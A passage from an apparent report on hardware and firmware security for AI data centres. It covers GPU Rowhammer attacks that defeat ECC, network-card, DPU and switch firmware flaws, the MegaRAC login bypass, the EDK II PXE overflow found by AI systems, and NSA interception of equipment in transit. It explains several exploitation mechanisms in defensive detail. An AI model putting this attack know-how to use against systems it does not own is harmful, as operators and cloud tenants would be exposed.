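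The flip counts come from Lin and colleagues. Their figure for GDDRHammer is lower than the 129 in Hu and colleagues' own abstract.

Nvidia does not publish its ECC scheme, so Lin and colleagues worked it out from the errors they caused. Each 16-byte block has one check byte, which lets the GPU correct a single flipped bit and detect two. Three flips in a block can look like a single flip. The GPU then changes the wrong bit, records a successful repair and continues with bad data.

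The researchers hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, spending about a day per bank on each data pattern, and found 94 uncorrectable double flips and one triple flip. The triple flip was in a useful position and caused no crash, so they could continue with the GPUBreach method and reach root even with the IOMMU on. Double flips were harder to exploit because the GPU detects them and shuts down every program. But it does so only after about 10 milliseconds, and until then programs can use the corrupted page table. That was long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off.

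ECC is still worth having, because finding suitable flips without alerting the GPU took about four days, and this card had only one triple flip, the one that defeated both protections. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack reached root with ECC on for all four cards tested, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so its customers couldn't follow Nvidia's advice. Providers have a reason to leave ECC off, since it takes 6.25% of the memory and up to 10% of the speed on these cards.

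An attack that only aims to cause an outage is easier. Lin and colleagues could force about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error made the GPU unusable until a reset. They estimate that a cloud server under this attack would lose about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card at Nvidia's expense.

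### Which GPUs are vulnerable

All published bit flips on Nvidia GPUs are in GDDR6, memory that sits on the circuit board around the GPU. The confirmed cards belong to the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper. They include the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, workstation cards that cloud providers also rent out. The A5000 had the highest rate in GPUThor's tests, at about 377,000 flips per gigabyte.

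GDDR6 alone does not make a card vulnerable. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the A10, L4 or L40, which are GDDR6 data-centre cards, or on the newer Ada workstation cards. An RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory also had none. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* reported in April that cards with the newer GDDR7 seemed safe too.

Large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked inside the GPU's package. GPUThor produced no flips on the one HBM card tested, an A30 with the older HBM2. None of these attacks has produced a flip on the H100, which has HBM3, or on the B200 and B300, which have HBM3e. HBM3 and HBM3e both support error correction inside the memory chips, though Lin and colleagues expect that multiple flips could still defeat it. Nvidia's notice, as *GPUBreach* summarises it, lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

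Buyers of H100 or B300 servers therefore face no demonstrated Rowhammer attack at present, but that may change. The A6000 looked highly resistant in 2025, with two flips per bank, and a year later a better technique produced 14,311 flips.

### Nvidia's response and what has been patched

The Toronto researchers reported GPUBreach to Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Google paid them a bounty of $600. Nvidia replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer. The paper mentions neither a patch nor a CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track a vulnerability and its fix.

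That notice, NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025), dates from July 2025, after GPUHammer. It calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue" (DRAM is the general name for this kind of memory). That is fair for the bit flips, because Nvidia buys its memory chips from other companies (Samsung made those on the Toronto card) and CPUs have the same problem. But it doesn't cover the checks missing from the driver, which is Nvidia's own code. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, described them as "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Nvidia could fix them with an ordinary software update, without waiting for better memory.

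Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to keep it private until 25 August. Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, told its members that Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. OSG also said that GPUThor has no CVE number and that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

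Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. It blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and the double-flip version of GPUThor, but not GPUBreach or the triple-flip version of GPUThor unless the driver also checks its messages.

It is unclear whether Nvidia has added those checks since April, and OSG's bulletin doesn't list a driver version that contains them. Lin and colleagues successfully reused the GPUBreach method in work they reported more than five months after the first disclosure. This suggests that the flaw lasted at least that long, although they may have been running an older driver. Unlike the firmware, the kernel driver is open source, so buyers' own engineers can look for the missing checks.

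## Flaws in Nvidia's network cards, DPUs and switches

GPUBreach required an account on the machine, but a flaw in a network card's firmware may let in an attacker without one, because the card processes packets from anyone who can reach it. Researchers at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, demonstrated this in 2010 on a Broadcom card.

### The 2010 takeover of a Broadcom card

The network card examined in Duflot, Perez and colleagues' *Can you still trust your network card?* had a small processor that could restart the computer for a remote administrator even when the operating system had crashed. To do this, the processor inspected incoming packets before the operating system did and kept any meant for the remote-administration service, ASF. The researchers crashed the card by sending ASF a login request with an overlong user name. The specification allows 16 characters,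 but the firmware accepted up to 255 without checking the length.

The researchers built a debugger for the card's processor using specifications that Broadcom had published for developers of open-source drivers. They found that the long name overwrote the address of the code the processor would run next, so they could direct the processor to a short program inside the name. That program searched the card's memory for a longer one, which they had sent earlier in an ordinary packet. The card ran both programs before checking any password.

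The researchers then used the card to attack the host. The card keeps a list of addresses in main memory where it should put packets. The researchers changed one of these addresses, and the card wrote the contents of their next packets to the new address by DMA. They used this to add code to the Linux kernel that opened a remote shell whenever the computer received a special ping.

The attack worked only if ASF was on, and few cards supported it. The vendors released a patch, and an IOMMU could have protected the host's memory. But a year later, Duflot, Perez and Morin pointed out in *What if you can't trust your network card?* that an IOMMU does not protect the card, which can still copy or alter every packet. They also noted that many cards start from code in read-only memory before loading newer firmware, so even a patched card may be briefly vulnerable at each start.

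### What NICraft learned from the host's cache

In *NICraft* (2025), a team at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, looked for a way to spy on the host itself, assuming that the attacker already controlled the card's firmware. Their attack uses the CPU's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In a method called Prime+Probe, an attacker fills part of the cache, waits, and then times a second read of the same data. A delay suggests that another program has used that part of the cache in the meantime.

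A network card cannot run programs on the CPU, but it can deliver packets in fragments, which the operating system has to reassemble. The researchers found that they could use this reassembly code in place of a program of their own. An IOMMU would presumably not stop the attack, because the operating system, not the card, makes the memory accesses.

The card and a cooperating program on the host could exchange secret messages that bypassed the firewall, at 0.1 bits per second in one direction and 0.76 in the other. At those rates, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take between six and 43 minutes, and sending the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take more than 4,000 years. The researchers also used the card to detect when 20 people were typing, though not what they typed, with a precision of over 96%.

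This leak is real but slow, so an attacker with malicious firmware on a card would usually gain more by copying unencrypted traffic at full speed.

### The security case for DPUs

In a conventional cloud server, the hypervisor enforces the rules about which machines each tenant can reach. A tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor can rewrite those rules. Cloud operators therefore move networking, storage and isolation to a DPU, as Amazon does with its Nitro cards. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access between servers, puts the checks on the card because every remote request has to pass through them there and software on the host cannot change them.

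The second reason holds only if the host has no control over the card, which BlueField's default DPU mode does not ensure. Nvidia lists that mode as "host-trusted", and by default the server's administrator can switch the card to NIC mode with one command and a restart. This turns off the Arm cores and any rules they were enforcing. An intruder with root access could presumably do the same. Zero-trust mode blocks this command, but the operator has to turn it on from the card's side.

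A flaw can also let the host control the card in ways the operator meant to prevent. In September 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of CVE-2025-23256, a flaw in BlueField's management interface that let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration without proper authorisation.

If the operator configures the DPU well, a compromised host can no longer break the isolation between the server and the rest of the network. But the DPU becomes part of the trusted computing base of every tenant on the server, and the operator has to patch its operating system as well as the host's. Anyone who takes over the DPU can read or redirect all the tenants' unencrypted traffic, and the attack may not be visible from the host.

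The exchange is probably still worthwhile for a cloud operator, because tenants run their own programs on the host but not on the DPU. But tenants have to send the DPU commands and messages, and in 2026 Nvidia disclosed three critical flaws in the code that handles them.

### The 2026 flaws in ConnectX and BlueField

Two of the flaws are in the command interface, through which a driver sends commands to the card. Nvidia's descriptions of them, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), are identical. A user with access to a virtual function can send malformed input that makes the card write past the end of a buffer, which may let them run code on the card. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-23350* explains that any customer of a cloud that provides virtual functions could try this from a virtual machine or a container.

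The other flaw, CVE-2026-65094, affects BlueField-3. The card can imitate a standard virtual network device called Virtio-Net, so that a virtual machine (VM) doesn't need a special driver. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that a VM user with few privileges could use a crafted message to write data of their choice to an address they choose. An attacker can often use such a write to take control of the device.

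| Flaw | Where it is | Severity (out of 10) | Who could exploit it | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23350 | Command interface of ConnectX and BlueField | 9.0 | A tenant with a virtual function | General releases before 46.3008; long-term releases before 43.8002 (2024), 39.8002 (2023) and 35.8002 (2022) |
| CVE-2025-23351 | Command interface of ConnectX and BlueField | 9.0 | A tenant with a virtual function | The same, plus ConnectX-4 before 28.4702 and ConnectX-4 Lx before 32.1908 |
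| CVE-2026-65094 | Virtio-Net on BlueField-3 | 9.0 | A low-privileged user of a virtual machine | General releases before 25.10.6; long-term releases before 25.10.2 (2025), 24.10.50 (2024) and 23.10.23 (2023) |

The scores are high because the attacks need few privileges and no action by a victim, and because the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. An earlier flaw in the same products, CVE-2025-23299, could also let an attacker run code on the device, but only a privileged user of the host could exploit it. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU120620 Out-of-bounds write in ConnectX Firmware and BlueField* (2025) rates it as low risk. The 2026 flaws are worse for a cloud operator because its customers can exploit them.

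Putting a BlueField-3 into NIC mode would presumably remove the Virtio-Net flaw, but it would not remove the other two, which also affect ordinary ConnectX cards. The table omits the first part of each firmware version number, which denotes the card model. The ConnectX-8 cards in a DGX B300 should therefore be safe from both command-interface flaws if they run 40.47.3576, the long-term release that Nvidia (2026) published in June. Nvidia provides security patches for such releases for up to three years.

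#### When Nvidia knew, and when customers did

Nvidia reserved the CVE numbers for both command-interface flaws on 14 January 2025 and published the records on 1 July 2026. The gap does not show how long Nvidia knew about the flaws, because companies reserve CVE numbers in blocks and assign them later, as they learn of flaws. On its acknowledgements page, Nvidia credits two nearby numbers, CVE-2025-23348 and CVE-2025-23352, to unrelated research teams.

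The firmware itself is better evidence of when Nvidia knew. The record for CVE-2025-23351 gives build 32.1908 as the first safe version for the ConnectX-4 Lx, and the UAE Cyber Security Council's advisory listed that build as due in September 2025. Nvidia may therefore have known about this flaw at least nine months before it told the public, although the build could have removed the flaw as a side effect of other changes. Newer cards also had safe firmware before July. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), an advisory first issued in March, offered version 46.3048.

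Waiting to publish a flaw gives customers time to update before attackers learn where to look. But customers must then decide whether to install an update, which can interrupt service, without knowing that it fixes a critical flaw.

Nvidia released the patch for CVE-2026-65094 on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026), but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-65094* (2026) dates the record in the public CVE database to 20 November, 115 days later. Operators who relied on a scanner that uses that database could easily have missed the flaw until November, although they could have acted in July if they had read Nvidia's bulletins.

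#### What is publicly known about the attacks

Nobody appears to have published a working attack on any of the three. In August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) put the estimated likelihood of exploitation below 1%, and the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. By 20 November, OffSeq had found no public exploit code for the BlueField-3 flaw and no reports of attacks.

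Nvidia found the BlueField-3 flaw itself. Its acknowledgements list no outside finder for the other two, so it probably found those as well. That is a good sign about its internal testing, but it leaves the public with little more than the sentence or two in each record. Outsiders can't tell from these records how hard the attacks are in practice or whether code on the card could reach another tenant's memory. SentinelOne warns that an attacker could intercept traffic and stay hidden below the operating system. Secure boot should at least stop altered firmware from surviving a restart, but a busy server may run for months without restarting.

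### How far outsiders can inspect the firmware

Outsiders could study the Broadcom card in unusual detail. In *Closer to metal*, Delugré (2011) reverse engineered its firmware and wrote a replacement. ConnectX is much harder to study. Its main firmware runs on processors with an architecture called iRISC, and three Danish hackers spent about half a year working out how it works. In July 2024 they published their tools and slides, which cover the ConnectX-5.

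Rudloff, Svensson and Søholm (2024) asked Nvidia for documentation or source code in *ConnectX/iRISC research*, a message to the Linux networking developers, and offered to look for vulnerabilities together. They wrote that they had "no idea about the impact" of what they had published. Nvidia later thanked them by name on its acknowledgements page but did not link them to any CVE number. Nothing public connects their work to the command-interface flaws that Nvidia disclosed two years later.

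Their project shows that a small group can make progress without the vendor's help, but a buyer could not rely on such work as an audit. The group spent half a year learning to read the code for one generation of card, before anyone had checked it for flaws. A buyer would also have to repeat at least some of the checking for each new release.

Another approach is to watch the card while it runs. Duflot, Perez and Morin built a monitor called NAVIS, which runs on the host and follows the Broadcom card's processor one instruction at a time. If the processor starts to execute code from memory that should hold only data, NAVIS treats this as an attack. This method requires the host to have access to the card's internals, but zero-trust mode on a BlueField can block the host from using the card's tracing functions and hardware counters. These restrictions protect the DPU from a hostile host, but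 they also make it harder for an honest host to notice that an attacker has taken over the DPU.

### What NIC and DPU attestation adds

Nvidia's network cards and DPUs can now produce attestation reports, much as its GPUs do. According to Nvidia's documentation, the system uses SPDM, the same protocol as the GPU driver, and a public web service that supplies the certificates. The reference values still come from Nvidia, but they are in CoRIM, a format from the internet standards body IETF, so a buyer should be able to check the reports with another company's software.

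After 1 July, an operator could have used these reports to find every card with firmware older than 46.3008 and keep tenants off those cards until they were updated. A tenant could identify and avoid such cards if the cloud provider passed on the reports.

Attestation would probably not reveal an attacker who had used one of the 2026 flaws, because the card measures its firmware as it starts and these attacks change memory afterwards. In 2011, Duflot and colleagues considered a method for checking the entire memory of a running device. They doubted it would suit network cards, because the device has to stop its normal work during the check. On an Apple keyboard, a far simpler device, the check took up to two seconds.

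Nvidia can publish reference values for its own DPU firmware, but the cloud operator chooses much of the software on the DPU's Arm cores, including the virtual switch that separates tenants. Tenants would also need the operator to publish measurements of that software, and they would need a reason to trust it.

### Switches and the software that manages them

A switch carries traffic for many servers, so an attacker who controls one can drop or redirect far more traffic than an attacker who controls a single network card. The attacker can also read any unencrypted traffic that passes through the switch.

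In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed three high-severity flaws in its switch operating systems, all found by its own staff. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes two in Cumulus Linux, which runs on Ethernet switches. One lets a local user gain privileges. The other, CVE-2026-24184, is more serious because the attacker doesn't need to log in. A malformed frame in LLDP, a protocol that devices use to identify themselves to their neighbours, can cause a buffer overflow that may let the sender run code on the switch.

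Switches do not normally forward LLDP frames, so the attacker would need to control a device connected directly to the switch, such as a network card. In principle, a tenant could use a command-interface flaw to take over a card and then attack the switch from there, though nobody has shown this.

The remaining flaw is in the remote-login settings of NVOS, the system for Nvidia's NVLink and InfiniBand switches. The affected versions include those for the GB300 rack and the latest InfiniBand switches, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

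Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a fast type of network in which central software calculates the routes and sends them to the switches. Nvidia's product for this is Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). Control of UFM could be more useful to an attacker than control of any one switch, because the attacker could reroute traffic, remove the partitions between tenants or disconnect servers across the whole cluster.

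Do Son (2026), in *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws*, reports several UFM flaws from the same month. The worst, rated 8.8, could let a logged-in user gain more privileges and run code by sending crafted requests to the web interface. Another, rated 8.0, lets a logged-in user inject code through the plugin management interface. Nvidia had also built a fixed cryptographic key into the part that manages login sessions, so anyone who extracts the key from one copy of the software may be able to use it against others. There were no confirmed attacks.

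Nvidia made a similar mistake in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of servers that customers rent whole. In September it disclosed 14 flaws in the software, the worst of which was a fixed login credential rated 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). Version 2.0 fixes them all. Fixed keys and credentials are well-known errors that a source-code review should catch, so finding them in two products gives buyers reason to ask how Nvidia reviews its management software.

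Buying another company's switches would not remove the problem. Also in September, The Hacker News' *Critical Cisco Nexus 9000 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Remote Attackers Run Code* (2026) reported a flaw in Cisco's data-centre switches that let an attacker with no account gain root access.

### What SONiC opens

SONiC is an open-source operating system for Ethernet switches. Microsoft developed it for its own data centres and released it in 2016, and it runs on switches from many makers, including Nvidia. Buyers can read and rebuild the code that handles logins, routing and LLDP frames, so a buyer with capable engineers could fix a flaw like CVE-2026-24184 in SONiC without waiting for the vendor. The buyer could also change switch makers and keep the same operating system, which gives it some leverage over price and terms.

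The switch chip remains mostly closed. SONiC controls it through a standard interface, but the chip's maker supplies the software behind that interface, usually without source code, and any firmware inside the chip. The switch's manufacturer supplies its BMC and boot firmware. A flaw or hidden function in any of these could expose traffic, even if the buyer had checked SONiC carefully.

SONiC also covers only the Ethernet part of an AI cluster, so buyers cannot use it to replace NVOS on Nvidia's InfiniBand switches or on the NVLink switches that connect GPUs within a rack.

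## Firmware shared by many server makers: AMI MegaRAC and EDK II

Competing server makers often build their firmware from the same code, so a buyer who leaves one brand because of a security flaw may get the same flaw from the next. Unlike a buyer who installs SONiC on switches from different makers, a server buyer has not chosen the shared code and may not know about it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in two such products: MegaRAC, BMC software from the American company AMI, and EDK II, the code beneath the firmware that starts most servers.

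### How shared code reaches a server

When a server starts, its CPUs first run boot firmware, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. According to *Decoding UEFI Firmware* (Wei, Keown and Zimmer, 2023), firmware that follows the UEFI standard has largely replaced the older BIOS in ordinary PCs and servers, though many people still call it the BIOS. Many Arm servers and DPUs also use UEFI. EDK II is the TianoCore project's open-source code base for UEFI firmware. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports that virtually all major server makers use EDK II.

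A fix to EDK II usually passes through several organisations before it protects a server. TianoCore changes the common code, and a firmware supplier such as AMI, Insyde or Phoenix adds the change to the product it sells to server makers (OEMs). The OEM then adapts that product to each server model, tests it and signs it. Finally, the operator has to install the new firmware and restart the server. BMC software can pass through fewer organisations. AMI supplies MegaRAC directly to OEMs, and more than a dozen manufacturers use it.

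For example, a smaller flaw from 2026 involved the UEFI shell, a command-line tool that some companies build into their firmware. Insyde told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, that the flaw came from TianoCore's code. It also said that most of its customers were safe because they leave the shell out of the code that secure boot lets run unsigned. Two servers with the same code base can therefore differ in risk, and a buyer would need to know how the OEM configured the firmware to tell which one is exposed.

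AMI and Cisco were both affected. CERT/CC notified them on 8 April (Sarvepalli, 2026), and AMI confirmed the problem the next day. AMI published its advisory, *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026), on 8 September, 153 days after the notice. The advisory includes the number of the fixed version, though AMI may have given the fix to OEMs earlier.

### The MegaRAC login flaw

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, began publishing flaws in MegaRAC in 2022. In July 2023 it disclosed that an attacker could get past the login by forging part of a web request, and AMI fixed this. Eclypsium's researchers later examined the fix and found that it closed the original flaw, but a very similar trick still worked. They could not tell whether the fix was incomplete or another change by AMI had caused the new flaw, CVE-2024-54085.

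According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, MegaRAC can accept commands without a password if they come from the server's own operating system over an internal connection. The software identified these commands by an address in the request header. But the sender can write that header, so an attacker elsewhere on the network could pose as the server.

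The researchers used this to create an administrator account on the BMC of an HPE server, which gave them access to all of its remote functions. An attacker with such an account could install malware beneath the operating system, replace firmware, or damage components by raising their voltage. They could also put the server into an endless restart loop that the owner could not stop remotely. Data centres often put many BMCs on one management network, so an intruder who reached that network could attack every vulnerable server on it. Eclypsium rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 for a BMC on the open internet and 9.6 for one on an internal network.

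Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in products from three brands, though the strength of the evidence varied. It tested two firmware versions of HPE's Cray XD670 on real hardware and a third, the latest at the time, in an emulator. It also used an emulator for an Asus server, but only analysed the code for an ASRock Rack device. Lenovo issued a fix as well. A buyer who had switched from HPE to Asus to avoid the flaw would still have had it. The XD670 holds eight Nvidia data-centre GPUs, so the flaw affected servers built for AI.

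A search of the internet found about 1,000 exposed BMCs that might have been vulnerable, though Eclypsium did not establish how many had the flaw. The total is small compared with the number of servers in use, but it excludes BMCs on internal networks, which an intruder could reach after breaking into another machine.

AMI sent its fix to OEMs, and Eclypsium published its findings in March 2025, when it knew of no attacks. In June CISA added the flaw to the US government's list of exploited flaws. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies then had to install the fix by a deadline, but private companies did not.

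Eclypsium's post identifies no attacker or victim, so it is hard to judge how widespread the attacks were. The company sells tools that detect such flaws, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. CISA's listing is stronger evidence because it comes from a government agency and means that someone had used the flaw in practice. CISA listed the flaw three months after its disclosure. By then, careful operators could have installed a fix if their OEM had released one.

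OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, has had similar problems. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws that the security company runZero had found in OpenBMC's implementations of IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers remotely. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain privileges.

### The EDK II flaw and its limits

The flaw in EDK II, CVE-2026-97631, is in the code that starts a server over the network instead of from its own disk. Operators use this method, called PXE, to set up or reinstall many servers at once. During a PXE boot, the firmware may receive ICMP messages, which computers use to report network errors. The PXE driver copies each error message into a 504-byte buffer.

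Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, describes two mistakes in the copying loop. Once a message exceeds 504 bytes, the loop copies the excess instead of the part that fits. It also moves too far forward in memory after each fragment, because it adds the total length so far instead of the length of that fragment. A large enough message therefore overwrites other parts of the firmware's memory.

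An attacker needs no password but has to reach the server during a network boot, which lasts from a few seconds to a few minutes. The attacker can easily crash the server, but running code on it is harder because the attacker must know which firmware build it uses. This is less of an obstacle in a data centre with thousands of identical servers, which may all use the same build. Servers that boot from their own disks or are already running are not exposed to this attack.

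The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw to defeat secure boot in a lab. Their code first repaired the memory it had corrupted, to prevent a crash. It then disabled the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine started an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on. The root of trust could not detect this because the researchers changed the firmware after it had passed its own check and before it checked the operating system.

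TianoCore rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. That score overstates the practical risk for most offices, because few of their machines boot over a network that an attacker can reach. The risk is greater for an AI data centre that reinstalls rented servers between customers.

### What AI contributed

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system based on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at the result, the system compares possible flaws, removes duplicates, and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Google's engineers then wrote the demonstration attack on secure boot.

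Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, found the same flaw in early September using an unreleased research model. The model worked from the source code alone, with no crash reports or testing tools to guide it, and found the flaw by examining how the copying loop would handle an unusually large error message. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting an attack. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to TianoCore, whose developers refined it.

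Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) is partly an advertisement for the company's models. But TianoCore credited people at both Anthropic and Google, and Google's separate discovery is good evidence that AI can find flaws of this kind without needing much luck. Faisal describes the discoveries as weeks apart, while the dates in The Hacker News imply three or four months. Either way, an attacker with similar tools could also have found the flaw.

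This weakens the case for keeping firmware flaws secret while suppliers prepare updates. Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take six to 12 months or more to reach servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Secrecy for that long would have continued well past the second discovery. ThreatRoundup reports that TianoCore's maintainers now see little benefit in secrecy when another company's AI can find the same flaw cheaply. A few weeks of secrecy may still be useful if an OEM is ready to act.

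Krčmář reports in *Šestnáct let stará chyba v UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* that the fix in this case became public sooner than planned. TianoCore merged it into EDK II on 15 October and published an advisory a week later. Anyone could then compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw, whether or not server makers had updates ready.

### Who had a fix by December 2026

ThreatRoundup gives the position on 2 December:

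| Organisation | Status |
|---|---|
| TianoCore | Fix merged on 15 October and included in the November stable release |
| Microsoft | Fixed on 26 October in Project Mu, its own version of EDK II |
| HPE | Fixed firmware, dated 11 to 13 November, for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra |
| Supermicro | Fixed firmware for individual models, but for many older boards only on request |
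| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Amazon Linux | AL2 fixed on 30 October; AL2023 not affected |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Debian's stable releases not fixed; Ubuntu still evaluating |

The Linux distributions are on the list because they supply EDK II firmware for virtual machines. Updating that firmware protects the virtual machines but not the boot firmware of the physical server they run on. A cloud operator also needs an update for the server's firmware, which comes from a different supplier.

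Dell and Lenovo are missing from the list. Anthropic was working with Dell, Supermicro, AMI, Insyde, Intel and AMD on the fix, so Dell at least knew about the problem. That doesn't show when its customers will get new firmware. If Anthropic's estimate is right, many servers will remain vulnerable until sometime between April and October 2027, or later.

TianoCore's records could also mislead an operator. Reyes (2026) found in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that TianoCore's advisory still described the flaw as unpatched after the fixed release came out, and that the release notes did not mention the flaw. An engineer who relied on the advisory could have concluded that no fix existed, and one who relied on the release notes could have concluded that the release contained nothing urgent.

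ThreatRoundup had seen no reports of attacks. It found reports of exploit code in three public repositories, but warned that such code is often fake and designed to infect the computers of researchers who download it.

### How much time an OEM can add

The OEM's part in the delay is easier to measure for Nvidia's network cards, because Nvidia and Dell both publish dated notices about the same flaws. Nvidia announced CVE-2025-23299, which affects ConnectX and BlueField cards, on 21 October 2025, and Dell's advisory is dated 3 March 2026. For CVE-2025-23256, the flaw in BlueField's management interface, Nvidia's notice is dated 2 September 2025 and Dell's 26 February 2026.

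| Flaw | First date | Later date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299, network cards | Nvidia's bulletin | Dell's advisory | 133 |
| CVE-2025-23256, BlueField | Nvidia's bulletin | Dell's advisory | 177 |
| CVE-2026-97631, EDK II | TianoCore's merged fix | HPE's fixed firmware | 27 to 29 |

The Dell figures measure the time between announcements. Dell may have posted the fixed firmware before it published the advisories, so an attentive customer could have installed it sooner. But Nvidia may have had fixes ready before its own bulletins, which would make the real delay longer. Either way, a customer who waited for Dell's notice would have learned of these flaws four to six months after the public did.

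HPE's much shorter time does not prove that it is generally faster than Dell. The EDK II flaw was critical and widely reported, while the two Nvidia flaws required access that few outside attackers would have. HPE may also have begun work before TianoCore merged the fix. But HPE built firmware for several product lines within a month, so a delay of four months or more is not always technically necessary. Some of the delay probably reflects how urgent the OEM considers the flaw and how many models it has to test.

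The OEM's work is also only part of the delay in patching a server. TianoCore merged the EDK II fix about five months after Google found the flaw, which was longer than HPE then took to prepare its firmware. After an OEM releases an update, operators may wait weeks for a chance to restart their servers.

### Why open code did not prevent the flaw

The faulty code dates from April 2008, and anyone could read it for the next 18 years. Early reports called it 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when developers carried the mistake into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and fuzzing projects fed it malformed input to try to crash it, but none of them caught the mistake.

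In January 2024, the security firm Quarkslab announced nine flaws in NetworkPkg, the part of EDK II that contains the PXE driver, in a notice archived by Openwall (2024). Quarkslab had made only a "cursory inspection". SecurityWeek listed Microsoft, Arm, Insyde, Phoenix and AMI among the companies that used the vulnerable package. When a quick look finds nine flaws, there are usually more, and companies of that size could have afforded a thorough review.

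NetworkPkg has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the unmaintained package that most needed one. Each company that used the code could hope another would maintain it. Buyers were even less likely to step in, since most had no reason to know their servers contained it.

The amount of code is another obstacle. The firmware security company Binarly (2026) counted 7.1 million lines of C in a laptop's UEFI firmware and 8.9 million in a BMC's software, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. Binarly counted lines in code reconstructed from compiled binaries, so the original source may be shorter, but it is still far more than a buyer's security team could read.

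Open source code made the flaw easier to find and fix once someone looked hard enough. Anthropic's model could work directly from the source, and the company could offer TianoCore a finished correction. Microsoft added the fix to Project Mu within 11 days of the merge. The code's public history also let researchers work out how old the mistake was and which releases contained it.

With MegaRAC, Eclypsium first had to turn the finished firmware back into readable code. This was possible because AMI does not encrypt its firmware, whereas Nvidia encrypted the T4's. Even then, an OEM had to wait for AMI's fix before it could send one to customers.

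Whether the code is open or closed, the operator of a physical server still needs the server's maker to sign the firmware. Since October, the owner of an older Supermicro board has been able to read and compile the corrected EDK II code, but still has to ask Supermicro for firmware that the board will run.

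## Equipment and code altered before delivery

The flaws in MegaRAC and EDK II were programming mistakes. Few cases of deliberate tampering before delivery are public, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Cisco equipment opened in transit

The best evidence of tampering in transit is an internal article written in June 2010 by a manager at the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets and diverted them to a secret location. Its staff installed beacons, implants that later contact the agency over the network, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. One beacon contacted the agency after several months, and the agency used it to break further into the device and survey the network around it.

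The article became public in 2014 with Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*. It does not name any manufacturer, and the link to Cisco comes from a photograph of agency staff opening a box with the company's logo on it, as Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* points out. Cisco reviewed the allegations in *Customer Recommendations* and found nothing in them about specific products or implant techniques. The practice is well documented, and at least one Cisco box seems to have gone through it, but the public does not know which models the agency altered, how many, or how the beacons worked. Other NSA documents, which Maass describes in *Core Secrets*, suggest that undercover agents abroad may also intercept equipment and install implants.

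The documents contain no indication that Cisco helped. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder, according to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015).

### Unauthorised code in Juniper's firewalls

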